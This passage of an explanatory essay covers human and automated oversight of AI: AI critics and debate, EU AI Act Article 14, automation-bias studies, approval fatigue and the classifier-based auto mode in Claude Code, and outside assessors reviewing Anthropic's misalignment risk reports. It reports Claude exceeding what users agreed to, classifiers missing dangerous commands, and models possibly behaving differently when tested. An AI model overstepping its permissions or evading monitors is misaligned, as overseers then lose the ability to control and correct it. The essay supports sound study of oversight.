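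Facebook's feed already learned from consequences, such as whether people commented after seeing a post, and it still rewarded publishers for starting arguments. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward when users are dissatisfied, but this safeguard works only if users notice the harm, and the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs apparently did not.

### AI critics and debates

Developers can also keep human judges and give them help. Karch now sends one of his old papers to Astra every day, and he told Kagan-Kans that it comments on nearly all of them. Once a model points to the line, he may need only minutes to confirm a mistake he overlooked for years.

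McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of help at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by training a model to criticise code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms.

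More recent critics work on research mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its area. Without using a formal proof checker, the verifier found significant mistakes in all 11, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. A verifier that objected to everything would get the same result, so the count doesn't show skill by itself. The objections are useful because a specialist can examine each one. If a verifier finds nothing wrong, the specialist has no particular step to examine and learns much less.

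In a debate, two models argue for different answers and criticise each other in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates about stories they weren't allowed to read. The models had the text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. People picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. A single persuasive answer can mislead readers, as Wen and colleagues found with models trained for approval, but in a debate the opposing model has a reason to point out the answer's errors.

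However, the judges in this experiment lacked information rather than ability, since they would have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In the Yang–Mills case, one debater could have told a layperson that OpenAI's formal theorem was too weak and the other could have denied it, but the layperson would have needed to know a good deal of physics to tell which was right.

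## How people approve, interrupt and audit AI systems in use

The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could spend weeks on it because the delay did little harm. People who correct AI systems in everyday use rarely have that long. A caseworker may have a few minutes to decide whether to follow a system's recommendation, and a programmer may have seconds to approve a command that an AI agent proposes. Outside assessors may have months, but they have to examine a whole company.

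All of these people exercise human oversight, the ability to understand, approve, interrupt and correct an AI system. To do it well, they need the authority to change what happens, enough information to recognise a mistake, time to look for it, and an incentive to act when they find it. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release, but they had no authority to stop the release.

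| Condition | One decision | An agent's actions | A developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer reject the recommendation? | Can the user stop a command before it runs? | Can assessors publish findings that the company dislikes? |
| Information | Does the reviewer know enough to spot an error? | Can the user tell what the command will do? | Can assessors see internal incidents and unreleased models? |
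| Time | How many cases must the reviewer decide each hour? | How often does the agent ask? | How long do assessors have, and how much must they read? |
| Incentive | Does rejecting take more work than accepting? | Does the user lose anything if the command does damage? | Do assessors depend on the company? |

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under *Article 14* of the European Commission's official text, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

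The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The EU delayed the requirements partly so that companies would have technical standards to follow before they had to comply.

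Article 14 covers information, but it deals most clearly with authority, since it lists the powers to override and to stop. It doesn't limit how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour, or protect an overseer whose many rejections make the queue grow. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose competent overseers and support them, which could include giving them enough time. But overseers who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

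In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that such policies can therefore make matters worse, because the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems. For example, a city might buy software that scores benefit claims for fraud and require a caseworker to approve every score. If the software is unreliable, the caseworker will probably miss many of its errors, but the city can say that a person made each decision. The blame then falls on the caseworker rather than on the officials who bought the software. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

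Green wanted agencies to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively. This is reasonable because a city can test its caseworkers by mixing in claims that it knows the software has scored wrongly. But the right to override is worth having even if caseworkers catch few errors on their own. A claimant who can prove that the software confused her with someone else needs a person who can change the result.

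### Checking one suggestion at a time

A randomised experiment shows how hard it can be to catch errors, even in a task with clear right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a statement giving one value "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared these statements themselves to control which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong statement.

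Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, as we might expect when rejecting takes more work than accepting. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

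The extra work therefore made people less willing to object but no less accurate. Whether that is harmless depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong dose may injure a patient, which is far worse than wasting a few minutes querying a correct one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, but participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. People who don't understand the rules need better information, and paying them to try harder won't help much.

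Participants who had expressed negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations should consider such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But suspicion was unusually useful in this experiment because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting reviewer rejects 60% and 15%. With the experiment's mix of suggestions, the sceptic would be right 76% of the time and the trusting reviewer 71%. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 85%.

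Professionals are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

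Using AI may also weaken the skills that people need to oversee it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. If lost skill does explain it, doctors may become less able to catch the system's mistakes the longer they use it.

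### When a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to help when the person was better and to hurt when the AI was. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people and AI created something together.

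A simple calculation shows why a weaker reviewer can make things worse. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer 70%. If she replaces a random fifth of its answers with her own, the pair will be right:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

To do better than the system would alone, a clinician has to override it mostly when it is wrong. She needs to know something the system doesn't, such as what the patient said in the corridor, but she doesn't need to be more accurate overall.

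The experiments used older AI systems, and AI has since surpassed people at many more tasks, so the average result probably overstates the value of human review for those tasks. It also provides little evidence about a patient's own preferences or who should be responsible for a decision.

### Approval fatigue

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to make hundreds of small decisions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August 2026.

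If an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, a reviewer who rejects 7% at random will stop an average of 5 × 0.07 = 0.35 harmful requests, along with about 70 harmless ones. At a 3% rejection rate, the average falls to 0.15 harmful requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If five in 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to know which requests were harmful.

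Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with text describing a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because testers missed dangerous commands more often as requests accumulated.

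The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer protecting her company's customer database might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify a product change, so it had an interest in the result.

That change made "auto mode" the default for many users. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the test. The table compares different reviewers on the same 1,000 hypothetical requests. Its figure for harmless requests that auto mode blocks comes from an earlier test, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions.

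| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped, out of 5 | Harmless requests stopped, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.15 | 30 |
| Rejects 7% at random | 0.35 | 70 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 0.68 | Not reported |
| Auto mode | 4.45 | 4 |

Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better solution, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Having a person check as well would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. This small gain fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the people were much worse at the task than the software.

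People may be more useful for catching mistakes about what the user agreed to. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows best what she meant, so a good system would ask her about that instead of asking whether every command is safe.

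Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Even so, one plan in ordinary language gives a user more information than 50 separate commands, and she only has to review it once.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about certain kinds of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds oversight for these users, but it may reduce oversight for a user who checks each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

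### From approving to interrupting

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, summarising an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reports that new users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

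Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

Interrupting is often a better use of attention than approving, but it only works if the user is watching and the damage is slow or reversible. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong file, the user can stop it and restore the old version. If the agent deletes a live database, the command may finish before the user has read it. The stop button that Article 14 requires has the same limitation. A sensible system would require approval before irreversible actions and rely on interruption for the rest.

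Software can watch when people can't, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When AI writes more code than people can review

An agent's finished work often goes to another person. In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

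The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

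These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The table converts them into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100.

| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than before, and even commenting on more of it. But the amount that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold.

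Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and didn't seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

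Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The problem was more likely a lack of time. The target also gave people a reason to merge changes, while a careful review that prevented a failure two years later would not have counted towards it.

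Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that human review generally fell as signs of automation increased. AI-written changes were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people rather than from how reviewers treat AI-written code in general.

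An AI reviewer can help by pointing a person to the line that needs attention, as AI critics do for other judges. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a developer survey with interviews, found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of review volume. The interviews suggest that teams adopt it because they already have too much to review. AI review also creates new work, since 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid.

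He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track which code people no longer read. This would at least make skipping review a deliberate choice. Fixing a typo on a help page needs less attention than changing how customers log in, but a reviewer under pressure may approve both without comment.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

People who use an AI system can't see most of what its developer does. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. Users could not have found the gap by reviewing commands more carefully.

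The same report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

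The reason a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgement itself. Good training may keep a model safe as it becomes more capable, but if a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next one may not be.

METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for this review, which it described as relatively lightweight. But that version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

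Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But a veto can mislead the public even when it is unused on a particular review, because a company could block the most critical reviews and readers would see only the milder ones. Similarly, visitors to Arena's leaderboard never saw the scores of variants that companies chose not to release.

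### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic has since given assessors better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

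| Arrangement | What assessors can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal report | Veto or redact them |
| METR's November review of Anthropic's report | The internal report and extensive other private data | Redact non-public information, though METR can say that it did |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions |
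| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined a different question, the risk from using AI to automate AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could also tell readers whether any of its findings depended heavily on information that Anthropic had removed, so readers who couldn't see the evidence could at least find out that some was missing.

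Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why assessors need to work inside a company. Testing only the finished model misses anything that goes wrong while staff use earlier versions internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it benefits if others accept the argument, but the point about earlier versions is hard to dispute, because testing that starts later can't catch a problem when it happens.

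Embedded assessors therefore have much better information than the reviewers who had only a report. Whether they have enough time is harder to judge. Six people can examine many more documents from inside the company than from outside, but they still have to choose which projects to look at. A company whose AI systems do a growing share of its research will also produce more research each month.

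Assessors can influence companies by publishing their findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. But none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a launch or order a company to fix a fault. Even when a finding is serious, assessors must rely on the company's management, customers or a government to act on it.

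Evaluators' conflicts of interest are also only partly resolved. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This removes the most obvious conflict, but evaluators still need the company's permission to do their work, and they may worry about losing access if they publish a harsh report. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.
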